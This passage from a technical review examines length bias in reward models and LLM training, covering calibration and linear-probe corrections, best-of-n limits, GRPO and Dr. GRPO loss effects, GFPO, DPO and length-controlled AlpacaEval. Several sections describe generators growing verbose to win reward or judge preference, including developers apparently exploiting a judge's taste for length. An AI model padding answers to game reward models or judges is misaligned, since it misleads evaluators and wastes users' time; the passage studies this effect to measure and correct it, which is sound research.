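Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, instead varied length by changing the generator's instructions. They compared answers that five language models gave when instructed normally, when asked for as much detail as possible and when asked to be concise. For each reward model, they measured how much the language models' win rates varied between the three versions. Of the ten reward models they tested, all among the highest-ranked in August 2024, eight were highly sensitive to the instructions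 and also did poorly on a separate set of 17 examples designed to detect length bias. Asking for detail changes an answer's content even more than rewriting it does, but the results suggest that a preference for long answers was still common among leading reward models that year.

### Three measurements of one reward model

Pooled correlations give a very different impression of the newer models from the GSM8K test. Fein and colleagues also scored the answers in RewardBench 2, a general benchmark for reward models, and correlated the scores with length across all prompts. The Spearman correlation, which compares ranks, was 0.61 for DeBERTa and ranged from 0.27 to 0.47 for the four newer models.

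AllenAI-Llama-8B, the model with the largest penalty for verbose rewrites, had a pooled correlation of 0.37 between score and length. A developer who saw only that figure would expect the model to favour long answers. In sets of 64 answers to the same prompt, the average correlation was 0.03 on GSM8K and −0.06 on AlpacaEval, a collection of general instructions. A developer who saw these figures would expect best-of-n selection with this model to change answer length very little.

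These results are compatible because they come from different comparisons over different ranges of length. The rewrites nearly triple the length of a solution, while ordinary samples from one generator usually differ much less in length. A reward model could score 150-word and 200-word solutions the same and still score a 477-word solution lower.

A preference for correct solutions can also hide a preference for length. In the GSM8K test, the incorrect solutions were about 13 words longer than the concise correct ones, so a reward model that scored only correctness would give slightly lower scores to longer solutions, on average. A reward model that also had a mild preference for length could show zero correlation between score and length, because the two preferences would offset each other.

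Even DeBERTa's within-prompt correlations, 0.17 on AlpacaEval and 0.30 on GSM8K, are well below those that Singhal and colleagues found, so better training of reward models can't fully explain why the recent figures are lower. The prompts and generators also differ, and they affect the correlation too. By the normal approximation, best-of-8 selection lengthens answers by about 1.02 standard deviations when the correlation is 0.72, but by only 0.14 when it is 0.10, the average magnitude for the five models on AlpacaEval.

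### Correcting scores after training

Two methods are meant to remove a length preference from a reward model without retraining it. They define the preference differently, and a test on sets of 64 answers shows how much the choice of definition matters.

Huang and colleagues treat each score as the sum of a calibrated score and a bias term that depends only on length. Their method has three steps:

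1. Score a large collection of answers and record the length of each in characters.
2. Fit a smooth curve that predicts the score from the length. At each length, the method fits a small regression in which answers of similar length count most, and it gives less weight to outliers.
3. Subtract the curve's prediction from each answer's score.

If 1,000-character answers score 1.5 points higher on average than 500-character ones, the method subtracts 1.5 points from the longer answer's score when comparing answers of those lengths. It needs no new labels, and calibrating 300,000 scores took 30 seconds on one processor. Across 33 reward models on the original RewardBench, the average absolute correlation between score and length fell from 0.293 to 0.023.

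The method assumes that quality is unrelated to length on average over the collection, and that the bias changes gradually with length. If longer answers really are better, the curve includes some of that quality difference, and the method subtracts it too. The curve also combines answers to different prompts, so it includes differences between the prompts.

Fein and colleagues change the reward model's internal calculation instead. Before giving a score, a reward model turns the prompt and answer into a long list of numbers called a hidden state, which we can write as a vector h. They average the hidden states of many long answers and of many short ones, and subtract the second average from the first. The difference, scaled to length one, is a direction p that represents verbosity. Researchers call a direction like this a linear probe. The correction removes the part of each hidden state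 that lies along it:

h_new = h − (p · h) p.

The reward model then computes the score from h_new. In many reward models the last step is linear, so that the score is w · h plus a constant, for some vector of weights w. The corrected score is then

new score = old score − (w · p)(p · h).

The factor w · p measures how much the reward model's score increases with movement in the verbosity direction. The correction lowers the scores of verbose answers when this factor is positive and raises them when it is negative, so it can correct either bias. In the GSM8K test, AllenAI-Llama-8B scored a verbose correct solution above an incorrect one 56% of the time before the correction and 76% after it. For DeBERTa, the rate fell from 84% to 47%, close to its rate for concise solutions. The improvement for Skywork-Llama-8B, from 67.7% to 69.8%, was not statistically significant.

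This correction works only to the extent that a single direction captures length. To check this, Fein and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish long answers from short ones by their hidden states. In the four newer models, it ranked a random long answer above a random short one at least 99% of the time. After they removed one direction and trained a new classifier, the rate fell to between 51% and 77%, where 50% is chance. The smallest model, Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, kept the most information about length.

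### The test with 64 answers per prompt

Fein and colleagues compared the two corrections under conditions like those of best-of-n, drawing 64 answers to each prompt from a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. They fitted both corrections on one set of prompts and tested them on another. On AlpacaEval, the calibration by Huang and colleagues almost eliminated the length preference as measured by the pooled correlation, whose absolute value, averaged over the five reward models, fell from 0.316 to 0.037.

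The correlations within prompts were very different:

| Reward model | AlpacaEval, uncorrected | AlpacaEval, calibration | AlpacaEval, probe | GSM8K, uncorrected | GSM8K, calibration | GSM8K, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 0.297 | 0.015 | −0.005 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 0.030 | 0.146 | 0.001 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 0.022 | 0.112 | −0.007 |
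| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | −0.005 | 0.134 | −0.008 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | −0.024 | 0.074 | −0.013 |
| Mean absolute value | 0.103 | 0.116 | 0.035 | 0.076 | 0.096 | 0.007 |

The calibration worked well for DeBERTa, which had the strongest preference for length. On AlpacaEval, it gave the three Skywork models a preference for shorter answers and strengthened AllenAI-Llama-8B's existing one. On GSM8K, it left all four newer models favouring long answers, with a larger correlation between reward and length than before. For Skywork-Qwen-0.6B on AlpacaEval, the normal approximation implies that best-of-64 would have lengthened answers by about 0.2 standard deviations before calibration and would shorten them by about 0.5 afterwards.

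In the Berlin Wall example, the reward model's scores don't depend on length within each question, but they rise by about 0.018 points per word when the questions are pooled. Subtracting that trend reduces the pooled correlation to zero. It also lowers the 300-word answers to the "why" question by about 1.8 points relative to the 200-word ones, although the reward model had no preference between them. The within-prompt correlation for that question drops from 0 to −0.66, and best-of-n now favours the shorter answers.

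Huang and colleagues fit a curve rather than a straight line, but when many prompts have answers of overlapping lengths, the curve can reflect differences between prompts, just as a line can. This would explain the AlpacaEval results if prompts with longer answers also tended to get higher scores. The opposite pattern would explain the GSM8K results. Harder problems probably have longer solutions with more mistakes, so their low scores would make length look like a disadvantage, and the calibration would raise the scores of long solutions to correct for it.

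The linear probe did better on the within-prompt measure, with a mean absolute correlation of 0.035 on AlpacaEval against 0.116 for the calibration. Its correlation was closer to zero than the calibration's for four of the five models on AlpacaEval and for all five on GSM8K. Part of this advantage may come from the data used for fitting. For AlpacaEval, Fein and colleagues built the probe from comparisons within prompts, using the two longest and two shortest answers to each, whereas they fitted the calibration to pooled scores. A closer comparison would subtract each prompt's average length and score before fitting the calibration curve.

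Lamparth and colleagues report the same correlations as evidence that a correction can pass a check on pooled data and fail under selection. Fein and Lamparth are authors of both papers, so this is one experiment, not an independent confirmation. Positive correlations on some prompts can also cancel negative ones on others in the table's averages. A reward model with a mean near zero could still favor longer answers to some kinds of question and shorter answers to others.

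A developer who checked the probe only on pooled data might have rejected it. On RewardBench 2, the version built from GSM8K solutions cut DeBERTa's pooled correlation from 0.61 to 0.07 but raised AllenAI-Llama-8B's from 0.37 to 0.44. The increase makes sense for a model that penalises verbose rewrites, because correcting that penalty raises the scores of long answers.

### A preference that fades with length

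A single correlation also can't show whether the effect of an extra word depends on how long the answer already is. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) found that reward rose strongly with length among short answers and levelled off among long ones. Their method, FiMi-RM, fits a separate small model that predicts reward from length without assuming a straight line.

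With such a curve, the correlation between length and reward depends on how long the generator's answers are. Suppose a reward model adds one point for every 50 words up to 200 words and nothing after that. Its scores would correlate strongly with length for a generator whose answers run from 50 to 150 words, but not at all for one whose answers run from 250 to 450 words. Training the first generator with this reward model would tend to lengthen its answers until they approached 200 words.

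A fixed penalty per word is also a poor correction, because the curve flattens. A penalty of one point per 50 words would cancel this reward model's preference for length among answers under 200 words, but among longer answers, where it has no such preference, the same penalty would make the corrected score favor shorter ones. A flexible curve like the one that Huang and colleagues fit avoids this problem, but if it is fit to answers pooled across prompts, it can still reflect differences between prompts rather than a preference about length.

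### When longer answers contain more

All these measurements face the objection that length may be useful. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2025) studied language models acting as judges, but its argument applies to reward models too. As Fein and colleagues summarise it, length bias is better explained by separating an answer's desirability from its information density than by treating it as a mere spurious correlation. Desirability covers qualities such as correctness, which an answer can have at any length. Information density concerns how much an answer tells the reader for its length.

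Suppose a reward model scores three equally correct answers to one question. The first has 100 words and five useful facts, the second has 200 words and ten facts, and the third restates the first answer's five facts to reach 200 words. If the score depends only on the amount of useful information, the second answer scores highest and the other two tie. If it depends only on length, both 200-word answers score above the 100-word one.

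Only the padded answer distinguishes the two reward models. If the generator rarely pads, its longer answers nearly always contain more facts, and both reward models have about the same within-prompt correlation between length and reward. Best-of-n then lengthens the answers by about the same amount with either model.

The GSM8K rewrites keep correctness fixed but add explanation as well as words. They can show that a reward model puts verbosity ahead of correctness, but not whether it responds to the number of words, the extra explanation or the style of the rewrite.

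### What a correlation shows about the objective

A reward model's training objective has no separate term for length, so developers want to know which features of an answer the model learned to use for predicting preferences. The within-prompt correlation between length and reward helps forecast how selection will change the length of a particular generator's answers, but it does not identify those features.

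A correlation of zero also doesn't prove that length has no effect on the reward model's scores. The model's preference for length may offset a preference for correctness, as it could on GSM8K, or the model may score medium-length answers above both short and long ones. It may also penalise only answers much longer than any in the sample.

Experiments that change one thing at a time give better evidence. Balancing the WebGPT labels by length almost removed the correlation, which suggests that the original reward model learned its length preference largely from the imbalance in those labels. DeBERTa's results on GSM8K suggest that it rewards verbosity more directly, because it could not recognise correct solutions of ordinary length. A researcher could test whether it rewards extra words or extra explanation by lengthening the same solutions with repeats of their own sentences.

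## What the generator supplies and what training adds

A reward model can affect length very differently depending on whether it selects answers or trains the generator. Best-of-n selection can return only answers the generator has already written, whereas training changes the generator, which can then write answers of a length that the starting model almost never produced.

### The longest of n answers

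A selector that chooses among n answers to a prompt returns one of them, so the returned answer cannot be longer than the longest of the n. The same holds for averages over many prompts:

mean length of selected answers ≤ mean length of the longest of n answers.

No selector can return longer answers on average than the rule "return the longest answer" does when choosing from the same samples. A researcher can measure this cap without a reward model by sampling n answers to every prompt and taking the average length of the longest answer to each. If a system's answers are longer than that on average, either its generator has changed or it draws on a larger pool.

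Singhal and colleagues report figures for such a comparison. For each of their three datasets, they sampled eight answers per prompt from the SFT model and kept the longest. They also trained the SFT model with PPO. The table gives mean lengths in tokens.

| Dataset | Starting model | Best-of-8 (estimated) | Longest of 8 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 130 | 141 | 230 |
| Stack | 203 | 228 | 249 | 257 |
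| RLCD | 59 | 98 | 117 | 94 |

The best-of-8 column gives estimates based on a normal approximation, under which selecting by reward moves the expected length a fraction ρ of the way from the mean to the longest answer. For WebGPT, where ρ was 0.72, the estimate is 100 + 0.72 × 41, or about 130 tokens. Singhal and colleagues don't name the model that wrote the answers they used to compute their correlations. If it was not the starting model, the true best-of-8 lengths could differ from these estimates, though they could not exceed the cap.

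On WebGPT, PPO's answers average 230 tokens, 89 more than the cap. No selector choosing among eight of the starting model's answers could reach that average, so training must have made the generator's answers longer. Sampling more answers would not be a practical substitute for training. If lengths are normally distributed, the gap between the starting model's average of 100 tokens and the cap of 141 implies a standard deviation of about 29 tokens, and the longest of n answers would average 230 tokens only for n above 100,000. Real answer lengths often have a longer upper tail, which would lower that number, but Nakano and colleagues used at most 64 samples.

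On RLCD, by contrast, PPO's 94 tokens are below the cap and slightly below the estimate for best-of-8. Training changed the generator there too, but selecting among the starting model's own answers could have increased length by as much.

The Stack figures are hard to interpret because Singhal and colleagues stopped every answer at 256 tokens. The PPO model's mean of 257 (presumably a difference of one token in counting) implies that nearly all its answers reached the limit. They write that after PPO this model tends to produce "unboundedly long outputs". Without the limit, both the PPO mean and the longest-of-8 figure would be higher by unknown amounts.

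The reward model could still be the cause of a mean above the cap, because training with a weak KL penalty can apply far more selection pressure than best-of-8. A reward model that favours long answers could therefore account for all of the growth on WebGPT. However, the token limits complicate this attribution. Singhal and colleagues set a maximum length of 156 tokens during PPO on WebGPT and RLCD, and raised it to 256 only when they evaluated the finished models. If the 156-token limit applied to the answers alone, the reward model never scored a 230-token answer in training. It could have rewarded the generator for not stopping before 156 tokens, and the trained generator could then have continued past that point when the evaluation allowed it.

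### How GRPO's loss treats long answers

The training algorithm can also affect length independently of the reward. In GRPO, an answer's advantage is the distance of its reward from the group's average, in standard deviations. The original loss then divides an answer's contribution by its number of tokens, so each token in answer i has the weight

A_i / L_i,

where A_i is the advantage and L_i is the length. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argue that this division makes wrong answers longer.

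For example, suppose a group has four answers to a mathematics problem, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. One correct answer and one wrong answer have 100 tokens each, and the other correct answer and the other wrong one have 400 each. The average reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantage is +1 for the correct answers and −1 for the wrong ones. The last column shows the weights if the loss is instead divided by a constant, here 1,000.

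| Answer | Advantage | Weight per token, GRPO | Weight per token, constant divisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 tokens | +1 | +0.0100 | +0.001 |
| Correct, 400 tokens | +1 | +0.0025 | +0.001 |
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −1 | −0.0100 | −0.001 |
| Wrong, 400 tokens | −1 | −0.0025 | −0.001 |

GRPO reinforces the short answer four times as strongly as the long one when both are correct, and penalizes it four times as strongly when both are wrong. Correct answers therefore become shorter and wrong answers longer, even though the reward doesn't depend on length.

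In this example, the two changes cancel in the first update, leaving the average length the same, if the four answers start out equally likely and the update can change the probability of each one separately. The average changes only if length and correctness are related in the generator's answers. When wrong answers tend to be longer, the division weakens the penalty on the answers that most need shortening. The loss's effect on average length therefore depends on the generator, as a reward model's does.

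Liu, Chen and colleagues propose a corrected version, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), which divides by a constant such as the maximum number of tokens allowed. It also drops the division by the standard deviation, a step that gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always or nearly never answers correctly. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, presents Dr. GRPO as one of three named repairs to GRPO.

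To test the correction, Liu, Chen and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters on competition mathematics problems, once with GRPO and once with Dr. GRPO. A program checked the final answers, so no learned reward model could have introduced a length bias. Responses grew longer under both algorithms while the reward was rising. After the reward levelled off, they kept growing under GRPO, but not in the same way under Dr. GRPO. On five mathematics benchmarks, the Dr. GRPO model's incorrect responses were substantially shorter than the GRPO model's. The researchers found a similar difference in length with a Llama model that had received extra pretraining on mathematics.

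Only the algorithm changed between the runs, so the difference in length is good evidence that the loss can add length. The size of the effect is harder to state because the paper plots the lengths without reporting the numbers. The growth that remained under Dr. GRPO needs another explanation, and the simplest is that longer attempts at these problems were correct more often.

*RL in Name Only?* (2025) adds evidence that the extra length comes from wrong answers. It compares two versions of a simpler fine-tuning method, one trained only on correct answers and the other on both correct and incorrect answers. The second version produced longer outputs, as the calculation would suggest.

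### The same division in PPO

PPO's published objective sums the contributions of an answer's tokens without dividing by the number of tokens. But Liu, Chen and colleagues found that all five open-source implementations of PPO for language models they examined do divide by answer length. They suspect that programmers carried the habit over from pretraining, where every sequence has the same length and the division doesn't change how much each one counts relative to the others.

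One of the five is TRL, the library that Singhal and colleagues used. The division may therefore explain some of the growth in the length of their PPO models' answers, if their version of TRL had it. But one of their checks suggests that the algorithm alone is not enough to lengthen answers. They ran PPO with a reward model trained for harmlessness, whose scores had a within-prompt correlation with length of about −0.3, and the answers did not become longer.

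*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the stronger claim that minimising the PPO loss is the main cause of longer answers. Its argument starts with generalised advantage estimation, which most PPO implementations use to assign credit. When the only reward comes at the end of an answer, a token's share of that reward shrinks with its distance from the end. Suppose each step back multiplies the share by 0.95 and the value function predicts zero throughout. The shares then add up to about 20 times the reward for any answer of 100 tokens or more. Averaging this nearly fixed total over all the tokens gives a value closer to zero for a longer answer.

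With a final reward of −1, the average loss is about 0.2 for a 100-token answer and 0.02 for a 1,000-token answer, so the longer failure is penalized less. With a reward of +1, the losses are −0.2 and −0.02, so the shorter success is rewarded more. GRPO has the same asymmetry. Training would push a generator that fails often toward longer answers and one that mostly succeeds toward shorter ones.

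To support the claim, the paper reports a PPO run on a distilled reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters and a limit of 20,000 tokens. The loss fell consistently as the answers grew, which the paper calls direct evidence that the loss drives the growth. This evidence is weaker than the paper claims, because averaging over more tokens automatically shrinks the loss, so it would have fallen even if something else had lengthened the answers. A better test is to train the same model with and without dividing the loss by the number of tokens, as Liu, Chen and colleagues did for GRPO.

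### Training on the shorter answers

If training lengthens answers by reinforcing long ones, withholding the long ones should reduce the growth. Shrivastava, Awadallah and colleagues (2025), in *Sample More to Think Less*, tested this with a method they call group filtered policy optimisation, or GFPO. It has four steps:

1. Sample a group of G answers to a problem.
2. Keep the k shortest and discard the rest.
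3. Compute the advantages of the k answers from their own average reward and standard deviation.
4. Update the generator with those answers, giving the discarded ones an advantage of zero.

The reward is the same as in their GRPO baseline, and only the set of answers the generator learns from changes. They started from Phi-4-reasoning, a 14-billion-parameter model that had learned to reason by imitating written solutions, without reinforcement learning. They trained it for 100 steps on mathematics problems and then measured its answers on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and coding. The table gives averages over the five benchmarks, with settings ordered by the fraction of answers they retain. The last column shows how much of the growth from the starting model to GRPO each setting removed.

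| Training | Fraction retained | Mean length (tokens) | Accuracy | Growth removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 9,500 | 69.2% | – |
| GRPO, 8 answers | all | 13,000 | 72.1% | 0% |
| GFPO, 6 of 8 | 75% | 12,900 | 72.7% | 5% |
| GFPO, 8 of 16 | 50% | 12,000 | 73.4% | 30% |
| GFPO, 6 of 16 | 38% | 11,800 | 72.3% | 36% |
| GFPO, 8 of 24 | 33% | 11,100 | 71.7% | 54% |
| GFPO, 4 of 16 | 25% | 11,500 | 72.0% | 44% |
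| GFPO, 6 of 24 | 25% | 11,400 | 72.2% | 47% |
| GFPO, 4 of 24 | 17% | 11,000 | 72.3% | 58% |

The reduction in length growth depends largely on the fraction of answers kept. Keeping 4 of 16 answers and keeping 6 of 24 removed similar amounts of growth, although the second setting trains on 50% more answers. Dropping only the two longest of eight had almost no effect. However, keeping 8 of 24 removed more growth than either setting that kept a quarter. Shrivastava and colleagues found no statistically significant differences in accuracy between GFPO and GRPO, so much of the extra length under GRPO was apparently unnecessary.

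Even when the generator learned only from the shortest sixth of its answers, its average answer length rose from 9,500 to 11,000 tokens. GFPO limits growth but doesn't reverse it, partly because it gives discarded answers an advantage of zero, so the update neither encourages nor discourages them. Among the short answers that remain, reinforcement depends only on the reward, so if the longer ones are correct more often, training still favours them.

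Shrivastava and colleagues also ranked the answers by reward per token instead of length, keeping 8 of 16. This removed about 80% of the growth in length, bringing the mean to 10,200 tokens. They attribute the improvement to penalties on long wrong answers that pass this filter, many of which a filter on length alone would have discarded without a penalty. On the easiest problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, the model trained this way wrote shorter answers than the starting model.

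The GRPO baseline also shows that removing the division by answer length doesn't always stop answers from growing longer. It used the loss from another variant, DAPO, which divides by the total number of tokens across answers and so gives every token the same weight. Answers still grew from about 4,000 to 14,000 tokens within the 100 steps, even though the reward included a penalty for long correct answers. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that equal weight per token strengthens both the penalty on long wrong answers and the encouragement of long correct ones, and that the second effect may be stronger in a model already inclined to write at length. They did not test this hypothesis by changing the loss.

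To find out what the extra tokens contained, the researchers had GPT-4o label each sentence of the answers to AIME 2025 problems by its function. GRPO increased the text developing solutions from 6,500 to 8,300 tokens and the text checking them from 1,900 to 3,100. On one problem, the GRPO model calculated the area of the same triangle six times, while the model trained on reward per token calculated it once.

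GRPO also lengthened answers on tasks outside the training data. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, answers grew from 10,300 to 13,900 tokens, while accuracy fell from 57.7% to 56.7%. None of the training problems involved programming, so the reward can't have directly favoured longer programming answers. The generator had apparently learned to write more in general.

### Preference training without a reward model

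Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains the generator on preference pairs without a separate reward model. For a pair with preferred answer y_w and rejected answer y_l, it minimises

−log σ( β log[π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] − β log[π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)] ).

Here π is the generator in training, π_ref is the starting model, and σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model. The loss falls as the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected answer's increases from its value under π_ref.

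Singhal and colleagues also ran DPO on their three datasets. Mean length rose from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 248 on Stack and from 59 to 68 on RLCD. On WebGPT, DPO exceeded the longest-of-8 cap of 141 tokens, though by much less than PPO did, so answers can grow past the cap without a reward model. But the preference labels still favour longer answers, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the labels from that of the loss.

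Gui and colleagues provide a better comparison, because they used one reward model for both selection and training. They fine-tuned Pythia, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, on dialogues and on summaries of Reddit posts. They then used an existing reward model to choose the best of eight answers, label the preference pairs and judge the results. They ran DPO and a related method, IPO, both on the original pairs and on pairs made from the best and worst of eight sampled answers. Best-of-8 barely changed the average length on the dialogues. DPO and IPO changed it much more, in some cases nearly doubling it, at settings where their win rates were comparable to those of Gui and colleagues' own method, which imitates best-of-n.

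Gui and colleagues trace the difference to these losses controlling only the ratio between two probabilities. Suppose training halves the probability of the preferred answer and cuts that of the rejected answer to a tenth. The ratio rises fivefold, so the loss falls, but both answers have become less likely. The lost probability has to go to answers outside the pair, and they found that in practice it tends to go to very long ones.

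Their method, BoNBoN, tests this explanation. It combines the IPO loss on best-and-worst pairs with supervised fine-tuning on the best answers, which keeps the probability of those answers high. The combined loss gave a high win rate with little change in length. IPO alone on the same kind of pairs did worse, and supervised fine-tuning alone improved only slightly on the starting model. The reward model's preferences were the same throughout, so the extra length under IPO must come largely from the training method.

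Gui and colleagues saw large differences in answer length that did not show up in their estimates of KL divergence. A developer who limits the estimated divergence therefore can't assume that answers will stay near their starting length, and should measure length separately.

### Immediate and historical attribution

All these comparisons depend on which model counts as the starting model. An instruction-tuned model downloaded as a generator may already write long answers because of earlier training with a reward model. Immediate attribution measures how much the current selector adds to the current generator's answer length, while historical attribution explains how the generator came to write answers of that length.

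Suppose a developer trains generator G₀ with one reward model, which produces G₁, and later runs best-of-n on G₁ with a second reward model. In the notation used earlier, the total growth is

[M(G₁, random) − M(G₀, random)] + [M(G₁, second reward model) − M(G₁, random)].

The second bracket is the immediate selector effect. Someone who has only G₁ cannot see the first bracket, so all the length in M(G₁, random) appears to be the generator's own tendency. The first bracket actually comes from the first reward model and the algorithm that used it to train G₀.

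The two answers can differ widely. Suppose a researcher applied best-of-n with a new reward model to the WebGPT model after PPO, whose answers average 230 tokens, and kept the limit of 256 tokens. Selection could add at most 26 tokens on average, even if the longest answer always scored highest. A researcher who considered only this selection step would attribute nearly all the length to the generator, although earlier training had added 130 of its 230 tokens.

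Length can also pass from one model to another through training data. Phi-4-reasoning averaged 9,500 tokens before any reinforcement learning of its own, so the immediate source of that length is the generator. But its developers had fine-tuned it on reasoning text written by OpenAI's o3-mini. If reinforcement learning had lengthened o3-mini's reasoning, Phi-4-reasoning may have learned that length by imitation. Shrivastava and colleagues describe strong models with this kind of fine-tuning as inherently verbose, which is consistent with the generator being the immediate source but doesn't settle whether earlier reinforcement learning produced the length.

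A pretrained model isn't always a clean baseline. When Liu, Chen and colleagues gave Qwen2.5 base models 500 mathematics questions with no instructions or formatting, the models answered every time, whereas an ordinary pretrained model would often just continue the text. The researchers suspect that the pretraining data contained questions joined to their answers, perhaps taken from the data for chat models. If so, the base models may already have learned how long an answer usually is, and some of those example answers may have come from models trained with human feedback.

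They also found that DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1-Zero, already wrote phrases such as "wait" and "let's check if we made an error" before reinforcement learning. R1-Zero wrote them more often, but answers containing them weren't necessarily more accurate. The generator already had the habit and training made it more common, so both contribute to the length these phrases add.

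Which attribution matters depends on what a developer can change. A developer who can replace only the reward model in a best-of-n system needs the immediate attribution, because a new reward model will not undo what earlier training did to the generator. The historical attribution is more useful to a developer planning the next round of training, but it requires answers from the model as it was before each earlier stage. For Phi-4-reasoning, it would also require answers from versions of o3-mini from before o3-mini's own reinforcement learning.

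## Comparing answers of equal length

Tracing length back through earlier training stages requires the models from those stages, which outsiders rarely have, so researchers with only a finished system and a baseline often compare answers of the same length. If the finished system scores higher overall but no higher than the baseline among answers of equal length, its advantage seems to come from length. These length-controlled comparisons measure how much of a gain in reward or win rate comes from length, but they don't measure the selector and generator effects defined earlier, which are differences in length itself.

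### Reward gains within length buckets

Singhal and colleagues used this reasoning to ask whether PPO had improved anything besides length. Their test has five steps:

1. Collect answers to held-out prompts from the SFT model and the PPO model, and score them all with the reward model used in training.
2. Sort the answers into buckets 20 tokens wide.
3. In each bucket, subtract the SFT model's average reward from the PPO model's.
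4. Average these differences, weighting each bucket by the number of answers it holds from both models. They call the result the non-length reward gain.
5. Divide it by the total gain in average reward.

Here is an invented example with two buckets and 100 answers from each model.

| Bucket | SFT answers | SFT mean reward | PPO answers | PPO mean reward | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 80 | 1.0 | 20 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
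| Long | 20 | 2.0 | 80 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| All | 100 | 1.20 | 100 | 1.98 | 0.78 |

Each bucket holds 100 answers in total, so the non-length gain is the unweighted average of 0.1 and 0.2, or 0.15. That is 19% of the total gain of 0.78. The other 0.63 comes from the shift toward long answers. Their share rose by 60 percentage points, and they score 1.05 points more than short ones, averaged over the two models (0.6 × 1.05 = 0.63).

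The table gives the results for the three preference datasets. The last column comes from a second set of PPO runs with a KL penalty three times as strong.

| Dataset | Total gain | Non-length gain | Ratio | Ratio, stronger penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2.0% | 15.1% |
| Stack | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53.4% | 56.5% |
| RLCD | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27.2% | 19.1% |

On WebGPT, the reward hardly rose among answers of similar length. Singhal and colleagues suggest that Stack's ratio is higher because its SFT answers were already close to the token limit, so PPO could gain little reward by adding length. The reward for answers to technical questions may also depend more on features other than length.

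The WebGPT ratio is based on few answers. The SFT model averaged 100 tokens and the PPO model 230, so most buckets contain answers mainly from one model, and a bucket with answers from only one model has no difference to average. Singhal and colleagues ran the stronger penalty to get more overlap. On WebGPT it reduced the PPO model's mean to 120 tokens, and the ratio rose to 15.1%. But the total gain fell to 0.20, so 15.1% of it is only 0.03 points of reward. On Stack and RLCD the stronger penalty barely changed the mean length, so it can't have improved the overlap much.

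The buckets also pool answers to different prompts, which can make an improvement look like a loss. Suppose the SFT model answers a "when" question in 50 words and a "why" question in 150, while the PPO model uses 150 and 250. The SFT answers score 0 and 4, and the PPO answers score 1 and 5, a gain of one point on each question. Only the 150-word bucket has answers from both models, so the test compares the PPO model's "when" answer (1 point) with the SFT model's "why" answer (4 points) and shows a loss of three points.

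Like the pooled correlation, this result depends on the arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores. If we subtract four points from the score of every answer to the "why" question, the gain in the same bucket becomes one point, while the total gain is still one point. A ratio computed from pooled buckets can therefore be too low or too high, and a safer test would match answers within each prompt.

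### Predicting the win rate at equal length

A regression can avoid empty buckets by assuming a curve for the effect of length. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) applies such a regression to AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions. A language model, GPT-4 Turbo, judges each answer against a baseline answer to the same instruction, also written by GPT-4 Turbo. The win rate is the judge's average probability of preferring the evaluated model's answer.

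The regression predicts the judge's preference from three terms:

P(model m beats baseline b) = σ[ (θ_m − θ_b) + φ · tanh(ΔL / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · γ_x ].

The first term is the difference in general strength. In the second, ΔL is the length of the model's answer minus the baseline's, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is a fitted coefficient for this pair of models. Because tanh flattens out, a very large difference in length has little more effect than a large one. The third term adjusts for γ_x, the difficulty of instruction x for the baseline.

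After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set ΔL to zero and average the predicted probabilities over all instructions. This estimates what the win rate would be if the model's answers were as long as the baseline's. For example, suppose a model has a strength difference of −0.4 and a φ of 1, ignoring the instruction term. If its answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the length term is tanh(1), or 0.76, and the predicted chance of winning is σ(−0.4 + 0.76), or 59%. At equal length, the length term is zero and the chance is σ(−0.4), or 40%.

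"Length-Controlled AlpacaEval" tests its method by prompting each model for concise answers and for as much detail as possible. GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% with the concise prompt and 64.3% with the detailed one. The length-controlled rates were 41.9% and 51.6%.

Length control also brought the benchmark closer to human rankings. Its Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on votes by internet users, rose from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models (the p-value for the difference was 0.07). The Chatbot Arena ranking did not adjust for length at that time, so the higher correlation shows that the adjusted judge ranks models more as voters do, including any taste the voters have for long answers. It doesn't show that length control isolates quality. The correlation probably rose because the judge preferred length more strongly than the voters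 did, or because developers had exploited the judge's preference. The models that lost the most places were open-source models trained with RLHF, which Dubois and colleagues consider consistent with exploitation.

### How much judges favour length

*Judging the Judges* (2026) separates a judge's preference for length from its ability to recognise quality. Its judges compare a base answer with an expanded version that adds mostly filler, and a complete answer with a truncated one. A judge that chose only by length would favour the longer answer in both cases. Three judges favoured the padded answers, with bias scores from +0.24 to +0.44, where zero means no preference. The fourth, a Claude model, slightly favoured the base answers, at −0.12. All four preferred the complete answer to the truncated one at least 88% of the time, so even the judges that favoured filler could detect missing content.

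People also favour longer answers, but language-model judges can favour them more strongly. In a comparison of spoken dialogue systems, *MTalk-Bench* (2025) measured a length bias of 17.3% for language-model judges and 12.9% for human judges.

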